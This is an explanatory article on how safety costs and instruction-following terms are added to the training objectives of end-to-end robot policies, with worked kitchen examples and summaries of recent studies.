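# Safety and Intent Terms in the Training of End-to-End Robot Policies

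## Robot policies, their training losses, and what gets added to them

A robot policy is the rule for choosing a robot's next movement from its sensor readings. For decades, engineers built policies from separate programs. One found the objects in the camera image, another planned a path between them, and a third turned the path into motor commands. An end-to-end policy replaces these programs with a single trained network that takes in camera images and outputs movements or a planned path.

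An end-to-end policy has no separate planner where an engineer can write a safety rule, such as keeping the robot clear of glassware. The engineer has to instill that behavior through training, which minimizes a loss or maximizes a reward. In the simplest setups, the loss or reward measures only how well the robot copies its demonstrations or whether it finishes its task, so engineers add terms for safety and for whether the robot does what a person meant.

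Suppose a home robot stands at one end of a kitchen table and a person asks it to bring the blue cup. The cup is at the other end, next to a red one, and a glass vase and a stack of plates stand in between. The robot's network receives the camera images, usually the positions of the robot's joints, and the sentence. A network of this kind, built on a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write its policy as a probability distribution:

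$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

This is the probability of taking action $a_t$ at time $t$, given everything the robot has observed so far ($o_{\le t}$) and the instruction ($l$). The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, typically billions of them. Many VLAs output a "chunk", a short run of future actions computed from one observation, and the robot executes the whole chunk before it processes new images. If someone slides the vase into the arm's path in the meantime, the arm continues its planned motion.

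In late 2026 these policies are being tested in industrial pilots. Google DeepMind released a new VLA on 10 November, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents as the company's most capable so far, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. The company reported 96% success in a pick-and-pack pilot with Mercedes-Benz, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Use in homes is further off. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, note that most deployed robots are still single-purpose industrial machines, about 5 million of them, and that the more versatile AI robots "remain glitchy". They calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the company's models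 are designed to stop work when a person enters their operating area, which would not protect the vase, and adds that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

### The two main objectives

Most VLAs start from imitation learning. People steer a robot through a task, often by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Li and colleagues give the standard loss:

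$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} -\log \pi_\theta\big(a^{i}_t \mid o^{i}_{\le t},\, l^{i}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and the superscript $i$ marks the actions, observations and instruction from demonstration $i$. At each recorded moment, the network assigns a probability to the movement the person made. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the total is small. The best-known public collection of demonstrations, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million from 22 kinds of robot.

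In reinforcement learning the robot, or a simulated copy, attempts the task itself and receives a task reward. For the cup, the reward $r_t$ might be 1 at the moment of delivery and 0 at every other moment. Training then maximises the expected total:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many attempts by the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes a cup that arrives sooner worth more than one that arrives later.

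Neither formula has a term for objects outside the task. For reinforcement learning, the consequence has been familiar since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its way. If the reward covers only the box, they wrote, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because the reward implicitly gives no weight to the rest of the room, so even a tiny gain in speed outweighs the damage. An engineer can add a penalty for damaging the vase, but rooms also contain electrical sockets and walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list and penalise every possible disruption.

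Imitation handles this somewhat better, because careful demonstrators steer around the vase and the network copies their path. But the loss measures only how much the network's output differs from the recording. If the network predicts positions, an error of two centimetres towards the vase typically adds as much to the loss as an error of two centimetres away from it. The network also never acts during this kind of training, so the loss doesn't include the consequences of its own mistakes.

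The instruction $l$ enters the imitation loss only as an input. If every demonstration had a single cup on the table, the images alone would predict the right movement. A network that ignored the words could then reach the same loss as one that used them, and nothing in its training would lead it to choose the blue cup over a red one beside it.

Measurements on current models support the safety worry. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 policies for unsafe events during two widely used simulated benchmarks, one of tabletop tasks and one of kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks. Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke at least one safety rule in 18–28% of episodes. In the kitchens, 38–56% of the successful runs broke one. The rules are strict. Pushing a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation, and so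 does tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees where the task does not require it. Many of the violations may therefore be harmless nudges. Still, the success rate is clearly a poor guide to how often a policy breaks the rules. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B but stayed within the rules less often, in 72.0% of episodes against 77.4%.

### Adding a term

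The remedy has the same general form everywhere. The engineer keeps the main objective and adds further terms, each multiplied by a factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}}(\theta) + \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)$$

The factor $w_i$ is the weight of term $i$. In reinforcement learning the same idea applies to the reward at each moment:

$$r^{\text{total}}_t = r^{\text{task}}_t - w_c\, c_t + w_g\, g_t$$

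$c_t$ is a safety cost, which counts or grades unsafe events and is kept separate from the task reward. It might be 1 if the vase falls, or the force in newtons with which the arm hits the plates. $g_t$ is an intent term, which measures whether the robot does what the person asked or meant. It might be 1 when the gripper closes on the blue cup and 0 when it closes on the red one.

A small calculation shows what the weight does. Suppose the robot can reach straight across the table, which takes 40 steps and knocks the vase over, at step 20, in 30% of attempts. Or it can go around, which takes 60 steps and knocks the vase over, at step 30, in 2% of attempts. Either way the cup arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the intent term left out, the expected totals are:

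- straight across: $0.669 - 0.245\,w_c$
- going around: $0.547 - 0.015\,w_c$
- not moving at all: $0$

With no safety term, the straight path is best. Going around becomes better once the safety term's weight passes about 0.53. Above about 37, the best policy is to leave the cup where it is, because even a 2% risk to the vase outweighs the benefit of delivering the cup. The usable range in this toy case is wide and easy to compute. A real robot has thousands of possible paths with unknown risks, so engineers have to look for the range by experiment.

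The weight on a cost affects only what the cost measures. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a household's requirement, such as not spilling a hot drink on a person or an animal, from its "implemented representation", the rule, cost or constraint that engineers build. The representation may leave out animals. In their other example, a desk lamp's cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher, and the robot moves the lamp and drags the pitcher off the table without ever touching it. A cost that counted only contact between the robot's arm and the pitcher would stay at zero.

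### Where the term goes

Engineers can add a safety or intent term to a supervised loss or a reward, or impose it as a constraint on training. This choice determines what the term can measure and the resources needed to learn from it.

**A term in a supervised loss.** Suppose the network predicts the gripper's path over the next second and the training data include the vase's position. A suitable term is zero while the predicted path stays at least 10 centimetres from the vase and grows with the square of any shortfall. Training software can differentiate this term to find which way to shift the path, without moving a robot or risking a vase. But the term depends only on the predicted path, so it misses whatever happens afterwards, such as a wobble or a cord. The safety signal can also come from comparisons. Fan and colleagues used their benchmark's safety labels for direct preference optimisation,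 which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one marked better than the other. This raised the safety rate of the VLA $\pi_{0.5}$ on one set of tabletop tasks from 85.0% to 90.8%.

**A penalty in a reward** can depend on any event that a simulator or sensor registers, including the breakage itself, and it doesn't have to be differentiable. The policy learns from many attempts which actions tend to lead to the penalty. Some of those attempts have to end in broken vases, which is one reason so much of this training takes place in simulation. GeRo, a training method for driving policies that Li and colleagues cover, combines two safety measures and an intent term in one reward. The safety measures are collisions and time-to-collision (the seconds left before an impact if everyone holds course), and the intent term measures how well the driving matches a language description.

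The engineer sets **a limit on cost**, such as an average of one broken vase per hundred runs, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training until the policy meets the limit. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes this as the main current approach to making VLAs safer through fine-tuning, but criticises it for leaving some violations in place or making robots overcautious.

Auxiliary losses and added sensors are easy to confuse with safety and intent terms. Many networks are trained with auxiliary losses, such as one for predicting the distance to every point in the image. Such a loss is added to the main objective with a weight, as a safety term is, and may well help the robot avoid things. But it measures what the network has learned about the scene and does not score outcomes, so a robot can estimate the distance to a vase perfectly and still hit it. GeRo has both collision rewards and an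 auxiliary consistency loss, which keeps the network's internal predictions close to those it made after pretraining and stabilises learning. The literature does not always separate these techniques from safety terms. Li and colleagues, for example, list a system that gives a VLA thermal and depth cameras among the training-time defences, although it mainly changes the robot's input.

The other related method is a runtime filter, which checks or alters each action while the robot runs, without changing the network. *VLSA* (2025) argues for such a filter on the grounds that penalties in training are only soft objectives.

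### Trading the cup against the vase

Scoring safety separately means comparing policies on two numbers, and a policy that is better on one may be worse on the other. The table gives invented results for four versions of the cup-fetching robot.

| Policy | Cups delivered per 100 runs | Vases broken per 100 runs | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 95 | 30 | Yes |
| Going around | 90 | 2 | Yes |
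| Hesitant | 70 | 6 | No |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The Pareto front is the set of policies for which neither task performance nor safety can improve without the other getting worse. The hesitant robot is not on it, because the robot that goes around delivers more cups and breaks fewer vases. We can therefore reject the hesitant robot without deciding what a vase is worth. We do have to decide that when choosing between going straight across and going around, because going straight across delivers five more cups but breaks 28 more vases.

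That decision is expressed as a weight $w$, the number of undelivered cups that each broken vase counts as. Going straight across scores best while $w$ is below about 0.18, going around scores best from there up to 45, and staying parked scores best above 45. No positive weight favours the hesitant robot, so if training produces one, something other than the weight has gone wrong. Perhaps the breakages were measured badly, or the learner stopped improving too early. The parked robot has the best safety record in the table but is useless, so a count of broken vases means little without the success rate.

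## Measuring safety as a training signal

A count of broken vases per hundred runs is enough to compare finished robots, but training requires a safety number for every time step, because the algorithm adjusts the network according to what happened at individual steps. To produce that number, an engineer can record whether a violation occurred, measure how close the robot came to one, or train a second network, called a critic, to predict future violations.

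In the table, a gripper moves straight at the vase and hits it four steps later. The engineer wants at least 10 centimetres of clearance.

| Steps until contact | Distance (cm) | Binary cost | Margin (cm) | Graded cost | Critic's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 0 | +20 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | +10 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 12 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 10 | 1.00 |

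The binary cost is 1 on contact and 0 otherwise. The margin is the distance minus the required clearance, and the graded cost is the size of any shortfall. The last column shows the binary cost a perfectly trained critic would predict if the arm held its course. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step further from contact multiplies the prediction by 0.9.

A reinforcement learner can use a binary cost only by comparing attempts that ended in contact with attempts that didn't. If all sixteen attempts in a batch hit the vase, they all get the same penalty, so the cost gives no basis for preferring any of them. If none hit it, a pass at one millimetre scores as well as a pass at 20 centimetres. The margin distinguishes those two passes. Moving the gripper a centimetre away from the vase also raises the margin by a centimetre, which gives the learner a direction to improve in.

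Graded costs have their own weaknesses. The cost in the table stays at zero until the gripper is within the 10-centimetre clearance, so the chosen clearance determines how early the warning comes. Distance is also a rough proxy for danger. A slow pass at 5 centimetres may be safer than a fast one at 15, and the arm's distance from the pitcher does not reflect the snagged lamp cord.

### Blame for harm that comes later

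Suppose the robot bumps the stack of plates at step 20, and the stack slides off the table at step 60, when the arm is busy elsewhere. Only then does the learner receive the penalty for the breakage. If it assigns that penalty to every earlier action, it penalizes harmless actions along with the bump and needs many episodes to distinguish them.

A cost critic narrows the blame down. It takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and predicts the discounted total of future costs, $Q^c(s,a)$. Training repeatedly moves each prediction towards a target:

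$$c_t + \gamma\, Q^c(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

This is the cost at the current step plus the discounted prediction for the next one. At first only step 60 gets a high prediction, but later updates raise the prediction for step 59, then step 58, and with enough data the predictions are high all the way back to the bump. Step 19 gets a lower prediction because most actions from there don't disturb the plates. The discount factor determines how much a breakage affects the predictions for earlier steps. At 0.99, a breakage 40 steps after the bump counts for 0.67 at the moment of the bump, and at 0.95 it counts for 0.13.

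The critic thus turns a yes-or-no event into a graded quantity without measuring any distance. Because the action is one of its inputs, training software can also differentiate the forecast to find how to change the action. But the critic needs examples of breakages to learn from, and it can only base its forecast on what the cameras show. If the images don't show whether the stack is leaning, the critic can only average over leaning and steady stacks.

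A sum of future costs can also rank outcomes badly. Take one path that stays 1 centimetre inside the vase's clearance for 20 steps, and another with shortfalls of 3, 10 and 3 centimetres. The undiscounted totals are 20 and 16, so the sum favours the path that touches the vase. *ShieldVLA* has its critic forecast the worst future margin instead, which is −1 for the hovering path and −10 for the other. Leaving out the averaging over uncertain next states, its rule is:

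$$Q^{s}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a'} Q^{s}(s',a')\}$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the current margin, $s'$ is the next state, and the maximum is the forecast for the best action available in $s'$. Suppose the gripper has a margin of 20 centimetres but is moving so fast that even the best next action has a forecast of −5. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the result is $0.2 - 4.95 = -4.75$, so the critic marks the state as unsafe before the gripper is near the vase.

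In practice, *ShieldVLA* searches for the best next action only when the robot chooses from a fixed list. For continuous movements, it uses the current policy's next action, so the forecast describes what this policy will do, not whether the robot could still avoid danger. The critic also learns where danger begins only by training on places the robot visits, which is a problem when unsafe events are very rare.

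### Costs from a few bad examples

All of this requires someone to supply the costs or margins. A simulator stores the position of every object, so it can provide contacts and exact distances directly. A robot in a real kitchen has only its cameras and other sensors. Grading every frame by hand would take a very long time, though marking a whole recording as bad is much quicker.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, derive a cost for each step from recordings of this kind. They start with a large mixed set of recordings, all good at the task but varying in safety, and 50 "non-preferred" ones that are good at the task and clearly unsafe. Neither set contains any rewards or costs. A network gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, and training compares the discounted total $C$ of a short unsafe clip, $\tau_N$, with that of a clip from the mixed set, $\tau_U$:

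$$p = \frac{e^{C(\tau_N)}}{e^{C(\tau_N)} + e^{C(\tau_U)}}$$

The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability that the unsafe clip has a higher total cost than the mixed clip. If the unsafe clip totals 3 and the mixed clip 1, then $p$ is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With the totals swapped, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore assigns a high cost to behaviour that appears mostly in the unsafe recordings, while raising the cost of behaviour common to both sets does not reduce the loss. A cost critic then forecasts future cost to account for delayed harm, and the policy imitates the mixed set while avoiding actions with a high forecast cost.

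The comparisons are sometimes wrong, because the mixed set contains unsafe recordings too. They work on average if the non-preferred recordings are unsafe enough. For a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, the average true cost was 616 in the unsafe set and 125 in the mixed set, and the learned costs matched the true ones well. For a swimming robot, the averages were only 155 and 110, and the learned costs matched the true ones only partly.

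Burnwal and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three that involved navigating around hazards, and reported an overall advantage of nearly 2.8 times over the best competing method. Replacing the learned costs with the simulator's true costs made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks and improved the results on one navigation task. On the other two navigation tasks, the policies trained with learned costs still had low costs but earned less reward.

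The method tolerates some bad labels. On one navigation task, it still beat competing methods when a fifth of the "unsafe" recordings were ordinary ones from the mixed set. Its results worsened as that share rose and as the number of examples fell from 50 to 5. The unsafe examples also have to show the task being done competently. When Burnwal and colleagues used recordings that were both unsafe and poor at the task, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested. A robot can fail at a task in many ways, and a small set of examples covers few of them.

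These tests were easier than a real kitchen. The policies used simulated state readings instead of camera images, and the researchers picked the unsafe recordings from the 30% with the highest true cost. People picking them by watching video would probably be less consistent.

### Scoring frames with a rubric

*ShieldVLA* has a vision-language model score safety directly from images, using a rubric of narrow questions with a description for each level of the answer. The paper argues that a single safety score from 1 to 10 would mix up different hazards and that its scale would drift from scene to scene. In the rubric for a small wheeled robot, a proximity score of 0.3 means that an obstacle is visible at a comfortable distance, and 1.0 means that the robot is about to touch it.

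Here is the rubric applied to an invented frame:

| Question | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Is the robot heading towards it? | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Is the robot touching an obstacle? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| How much of the obstacle is hidden? | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| How little room is left to manoeuvre? | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **19** | | **8.2** |

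The researchers set the weights by hand. For household tasks, they substituted questions about the hazard categories from SafeVLA, an earlier safety training method. These categories include fragile objects and blind spots.

A total of 8.2 out of 19 doesn't yet show whether the frame is safe. To find the dividing line, *ShieldVLA* uses one label per episode, which records only whether anything unsafe happened. It copies this label to every frame of the episode and fits a logistic regression with two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

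$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \rho) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\rho+b)}}, \qquad \hat\ell = -(a\rho+b)$$

Here $\rho$ is the rubric total and $\hat\ell$ is the estimated margin. If the fit gave $a = 0.5$ and $b = -5$ (again invented), the dividing line would be at a total of 10. Our frame would have a margin of +0.9 and a 29% probability of being unsafe. A frame with a total of 17.4 would have a margin of −3.7.

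Copying the label to every frame is crude, because if the robot drives safely for 90 steps and then hits a chair, all 90 harmless frames count as unsafe. The prompts also use inconsistent scales. In the one for a simulated car, a score of 1.0 means that no obstacle is in sight, the reverse of the wheeled robot's scale. The calibration can correct for this because $a$ can come out negative. The household prompt begins with the statement that the simulator has already detected a collision or violation, which is a strange premise for grading frames recorded before any contact.

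The scores were weak warnings. The researchers measured them by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random unsafe frame above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing. On 160 selected views from before contact, the five questions reached an AUC of 0.512. A larger model then reviewed pairs of frames that the rubric had ranked in the wrong order and proposed two extra questions, which raised the AUC to 0.608. On the household navigation task, the AUC for all frames was 0.548.

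### Binary against graded costs

*ShieldVLA* nevertheless trained useful policies on these scores. It compared them with policies trained in otherwise the same way on a binary signal, a margin of +1 when safe and −5 on collision. Success means finishing the task without a violation, and cost is the average total per episode.

| Simulated task | Success, binary | Success, rubric | Cost, binary | Cost, rubric |
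|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot navigation | 0.31 | **0.54** | **2.80** | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.65 | **0.68** | 1.60 | **1.44** |
| Household fetching | **0.60** | 0.49 | 7.14 | **5.50** |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 0.25 | **0.45** | **1.20** | 3.50 |

The graded costs raised success on three of the four tasks, but only two of those gains are large. The difference in household navigation is about as big as the variation between training runs. On the two tasks with large gains, the binary signal gave much lower costs, so the choice between the two signals there depends on how much a violation matters.

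*ShieldVLA* attributes the lower success with binary costs to their lack of information away from the point of collision. During training, a gate replaces the task objective with a safety objective wherever the critic predicts danger. With binary costs, the gate switched on too early and kept the robot out of safe areas. This explanation fits the results for the wheeled robot and the arm, which had fewer violations but finished less often, but not the fetching task, where binary costs led to more successes and a higher cost.

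The comparison also changed the source of the signal, from registered collisions to a model's scores for images, so it can't isolate the benefit of grading. Another result makes the rubric's contribution harder to judge. A smaller scoring model gave every question the same score on any given frame, and its AUC before contact was exactly 0.5. The wheeled robot trained on its scores still succeeded 56% of the time, against 54% with the larger model, though its cost was slightly higher (7.59 against 6.90). Perhaps the small model's scores were informative during contact, or perhaps the rest of the method accounted for most of the performance.

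True distances would settle part of this, but *ShieldVLA* tried them only with the simulated car. Success was 0.38 and cost was 1.13 with the true distance, compared with 0.32 and 1.30 with the rubric. Given the variation between runs, this is at most weak evidence that the rubric is worse than the true distance.

### Predicting contact before the robot moves

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains its safety signal on labelled collisions. Its main component is a video world model, a network that generates the frames that should follow from the current images and a planned chunk of movement. The policy can practise in these videos without hitting anything real. For each group of four tasks, the researchers trained the world model and its safety component on 750 simulated recordings with a collision and 750 without.

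The safety head, a small network attached to the world model, outputs a probability of contact for each of the next eight steps. Its labels are binary, but its outputs are graded, so they can distinguish between two plans that both avoided contact. To score a whole attempt, *SafeDojo* averages the 16 highest probabilities, so that many safe steps don't hide a brief danger. If an attempt has eight steps at 0.9 and 192 steps at 0.01, the average over all 200 is about 0.05, while the average of the top 16 is about 0.46.

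The safety head uses the world model's summary of the present scene and the planned movement, but not the generated future frames. On one task, adding predicted future states raised collision-free success from 48% to 50% but lowered overall success from 60% to 58%, probably because prediction errors added noise. Removing the safety head cut collision-free success to 38%.

The head's AUC on held-out recordings was between 0.91 and 0.97, far above the rubric's figures, although the tests differ and the head had the advantage of training on collisions from the same tasks. In simulation, with obstacles placed as in training, the policies completed 53.25% of attempts without a collision, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA. When the obstacles were farther away, along the arm's path, the rates were nearly equal, at 49.62% and 49.50% respectively.

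*SafeDojo* also includes five tasks on real robot arms, with ten trials per task. Its method finished 70% of the trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. Another world-model method, trained without a safety cost, completed 66% of its trials but only 22% without contact. All the unsafe training examples came from simulation, so the safety signal seems to have transferred to real hardware, though 50 trials per method is a small sample. The binary labels also don't distinguish a light brush from a hard blow.

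### Do general image scores anticipate danger?

If a general-purpose model could recognise danger before contact, engineers would not need collision data. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision—Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence. They used CLIP unchanged to compare rendered frames with descriptions of good and bad situations, such as a race car about to hit a barrier. The driving policy worked from numerical readings.

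Matching the good descriptions added a small bonus to the reward, while matching the bad ones fed into the self-adjusting weight on the safety cost. The table shows the share of catastrophic episodes, those whose cost exceeded four times the limit.

| Simulated setting | Training runs per method | Without CLIP | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
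| Driving, medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Driving, hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Car reaching a goal | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

CLIP helped in the hard setting but seems to have hurt in the easy one. Part of the improvement may come from cars that did less, since 28.6% of the hard-setting episodes with CLIP had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

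The scores also gave no early warning of contacts on a simulated race track, the only place Tetteh and Fleming looked for it. They checked whether the scores were higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a contact than at other times. All 96 AUC values were below 0.5, so the scores tended to be lower before a contact. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, with AUCs of 0.51 to 0.61. CLIP was better at recognising a contact already under way, with an AUC of about 0.8 on the frames used to tune the score.

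Even a perfect warning would not have helped set the weight, because the algorithm averaged the bad-situation scores over a batch of about 20,000 steps before using them, which erases the order of events. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated the weight without the averaged scores, it changed by at most 0.00036. A signal meant to anticipate danger has to reach the learner step by step, as a critic's forecast does.

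Image scores can also depend on how the description is worded. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 paraphrases of their instructions, about nine per recording. They asked vision-language models how far the robot had got with its task. Rewording the instruction often changed the answer substantially, and could change the judgment of the same recording from failure to success. Larger models and explicit reasoning didn't reliably make the scores more stable. Models trained specifically to score robot recordings gave much more stable scores.

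Jeung and colleagues measured progress on the task, but safety scores from the same kind of model could plausibly have the same weakness. A rubric with fixed wording avoids some of it, because every frame gets the same questions and the calibration is based on the answers to those questions. An engineer who rewrites a question should repeat the calibration. If the prompt also includes the person's request, the wording changes with each request. "Bring the blue cup" and "fetch me the cup that's blue" may then get different scores for the same movement.

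## Measuring whether the robot does what was asked

Robotics papers use the word "intent" for two things. One is the intention of the person giving the instruction, who wants the blue cup and not the red one. An intent term measures whether the robot serves that intention. The other is what people near the robot want or are about to do, which the robot has to predict. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that sorts objects into bins by a rule that only the person knows. A model scores the possible rules, and the robot discards the ones with low scores. If the remaining rules all put the object in the same bin, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks for help. This method required 5–30% less human help than competing methods.

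Such predictions concern unstated wishes. In the kitchen example, the person has said what they want, so an evaluation needs to measure whether the network uses that sentence.

### Why copying can leave the instruction unused

A recorded demonstration contains hundreds of images and movements but only one instruction, and people often record robot data by repeating one task in one scene. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drawer. If one is visible, the instruction probably involves opening or closing it. The paper derives a limit on how much a network can gain from reading the instruction when the scene already suggests what it is.

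The best possible imitation loss equals an entropy, $H(a \mid o, l)$. This is the average uncertainty about the demonstrator's action $a$ that remains for someone who knows the images $o$ and the instruction $l$. A policy that sees only the images can get no lower than $H(a \mid o)$. The gap between the two is the information that the instruction adds, and we can write it in two ways:

$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, l) = H(l \mid o) - H(l \mid o, a)$$

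The last entropy can't be negative, so the gap is at most $H(l \mid o)$, the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the scene. If that uncertainty is at most a small number $\varepsilon$, then:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{with instruction}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{images only}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{with instruction}} + \varepsilon$$

Suppose 99% of the demonstrations at our kitchen table are for the blue cup and 1% are for the red one, with one fixed movement for each. A network that ignores the instruction can assign these movements probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Its average loss is only 0.056 higher than that of a network that follows instructions perfectly, yet the robot would bring the blue cup to almost everyone who asked for the red one. If the demonstrations were split evenly, the gap would be 0.69. Including later frames shrinks the gap further, because an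 image of an arm already reaching for the red cup reveals which cup was requested.

The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction with little penalty in training, but it doesn't establish that training will produce such a policy. Xu and colleagues argue that it tends to, because a policy that uses only images is simpler. This is plausible, but only experiments can show how often it happens.

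*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) hid the instruction during training to test how well a policy can perform from images alone. The table gives success rates on RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, and on the four parts of LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark.

| Test | Images only | Images and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
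| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In LIBERO Goal, the same arrangement of objects serves several tasks, so a policy can't tell from the images alone which one to do. The 97.4% score there shows that ordinary imitation teaches a network to use the instruction when the data require it. A high score on the other tests is almost no evidence that a policy uses the instruction. The pilot shows that policies given the instruction could have done nearly as well without it on those tests, but it doesn't prove that they ignored it.

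Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more data in ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution. Re-recording the existing data would be expensive, though, so they also add a term to the loss.

### Rewarding actions that the instruction explains

The LangForce term starts from a ratio of two probabilities for the same action:

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, l)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(l \mid a, o) - \log p(l \mid o)$$

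The left side measures how much more likely the action becomes once the policy is given the instruction. By Bayes' rule, this equals the right side, which measures how much easier the instruction is to guess after seeing the action. At our table, the image-only policy reaches for the blue cup with probability 0.99, so doing so on request scores at most 0.01. Reaching for the red cup on request, with probability 0.9, scores $\log(0.9/0.01)$, or 4.5. The term therefore has most of its effect in the rare cases where the scene suggests the wrong action.

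The implementation is less direct. Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, which are extra slots in the network's input, to collect information for the part that generates movements. In one pass the tokens precede the instruction and can draw only on the images, and in the other they follow it and can draw on both. The term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$, compares how well the network predicts the words of the instruction with and without the tokens from the image-only pass. The total loss is:

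$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}^{\text{images+instruction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}^{\text{images}} - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$$

The two $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ terms are imitation losses, and the weights are $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. The network computes the image-only tokens from the images, so they can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't in the images. The implemented term is therefore only a loose approximation of the ratio. Some of the term's benefit may come from keeping the network's language ability in use. In one example, the trained model could still solve a maths problem in words, while an ordinary VLA produced gibberish.

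Whatever the mechanism, success rates rose. In SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the training data, the rate rose from 55.2% to 57.5% with the extra tokens and to 66.5% with the full loss. On RoboCasa it rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real arm asked for one of four vegetables succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. When the arm had a single block to pick up, successes rose from 21 to 25 in 30 trials for trained colours and from 2 to 9 for an unseen colour. However, APT later found a setting in which LangForce did poorly.

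### Supervising attention to the named object

A network's attention is the set of weights that determine how much each patch of an image contributes to a computation. Engineers can train it to favour the object that the instruction names. The idea is older than VLAs. Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a cup and pour its contents into a named bowl. One of their five losses was a cross-entropy between the network's attention over the detected objects and the correct object. They used a grid search to choose the loss weights, which were 1 for attention, 5 for the trajectory, and 1, 14 and 50 for three losses on timing and smoothness.

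In 100 new scenes, the arm completed the whole task 28% of the time with the trajectory loss alone, 51% with the attention loss added, and 84% with all five losses. When the timing and smoothness losses were added without the attention loss, it never completed the whole task. How much a loss helps can therefore depend on which other losses are present.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Sight*, apply the idea to VLAs for two-armed robots. For each training image, a separate network marks the region of the named object and of the gripper that should handle it. Leaving out the averaging over layers and examples, the loss is:

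$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\bar a_j - \bar m_j\right)^2$$

Here $\bar a_j$ is the share of attention on patch $j$ and $\bar m_j$ is that patch's share of the marked region. In an image with four patches where only the blue cup is marked, the loss is 0.255 if the red cup gets 0.6 of the attention, the blue cup 0.2 and the other two patches 0.1 each. It falls to 0.02 if the blue cup gets 0.8 and the red cup 0.2. The term has a weight of 0.1, and training removes the part of its gradient that opposes the imitation loss. The robot doesn't need the marked regions after training.

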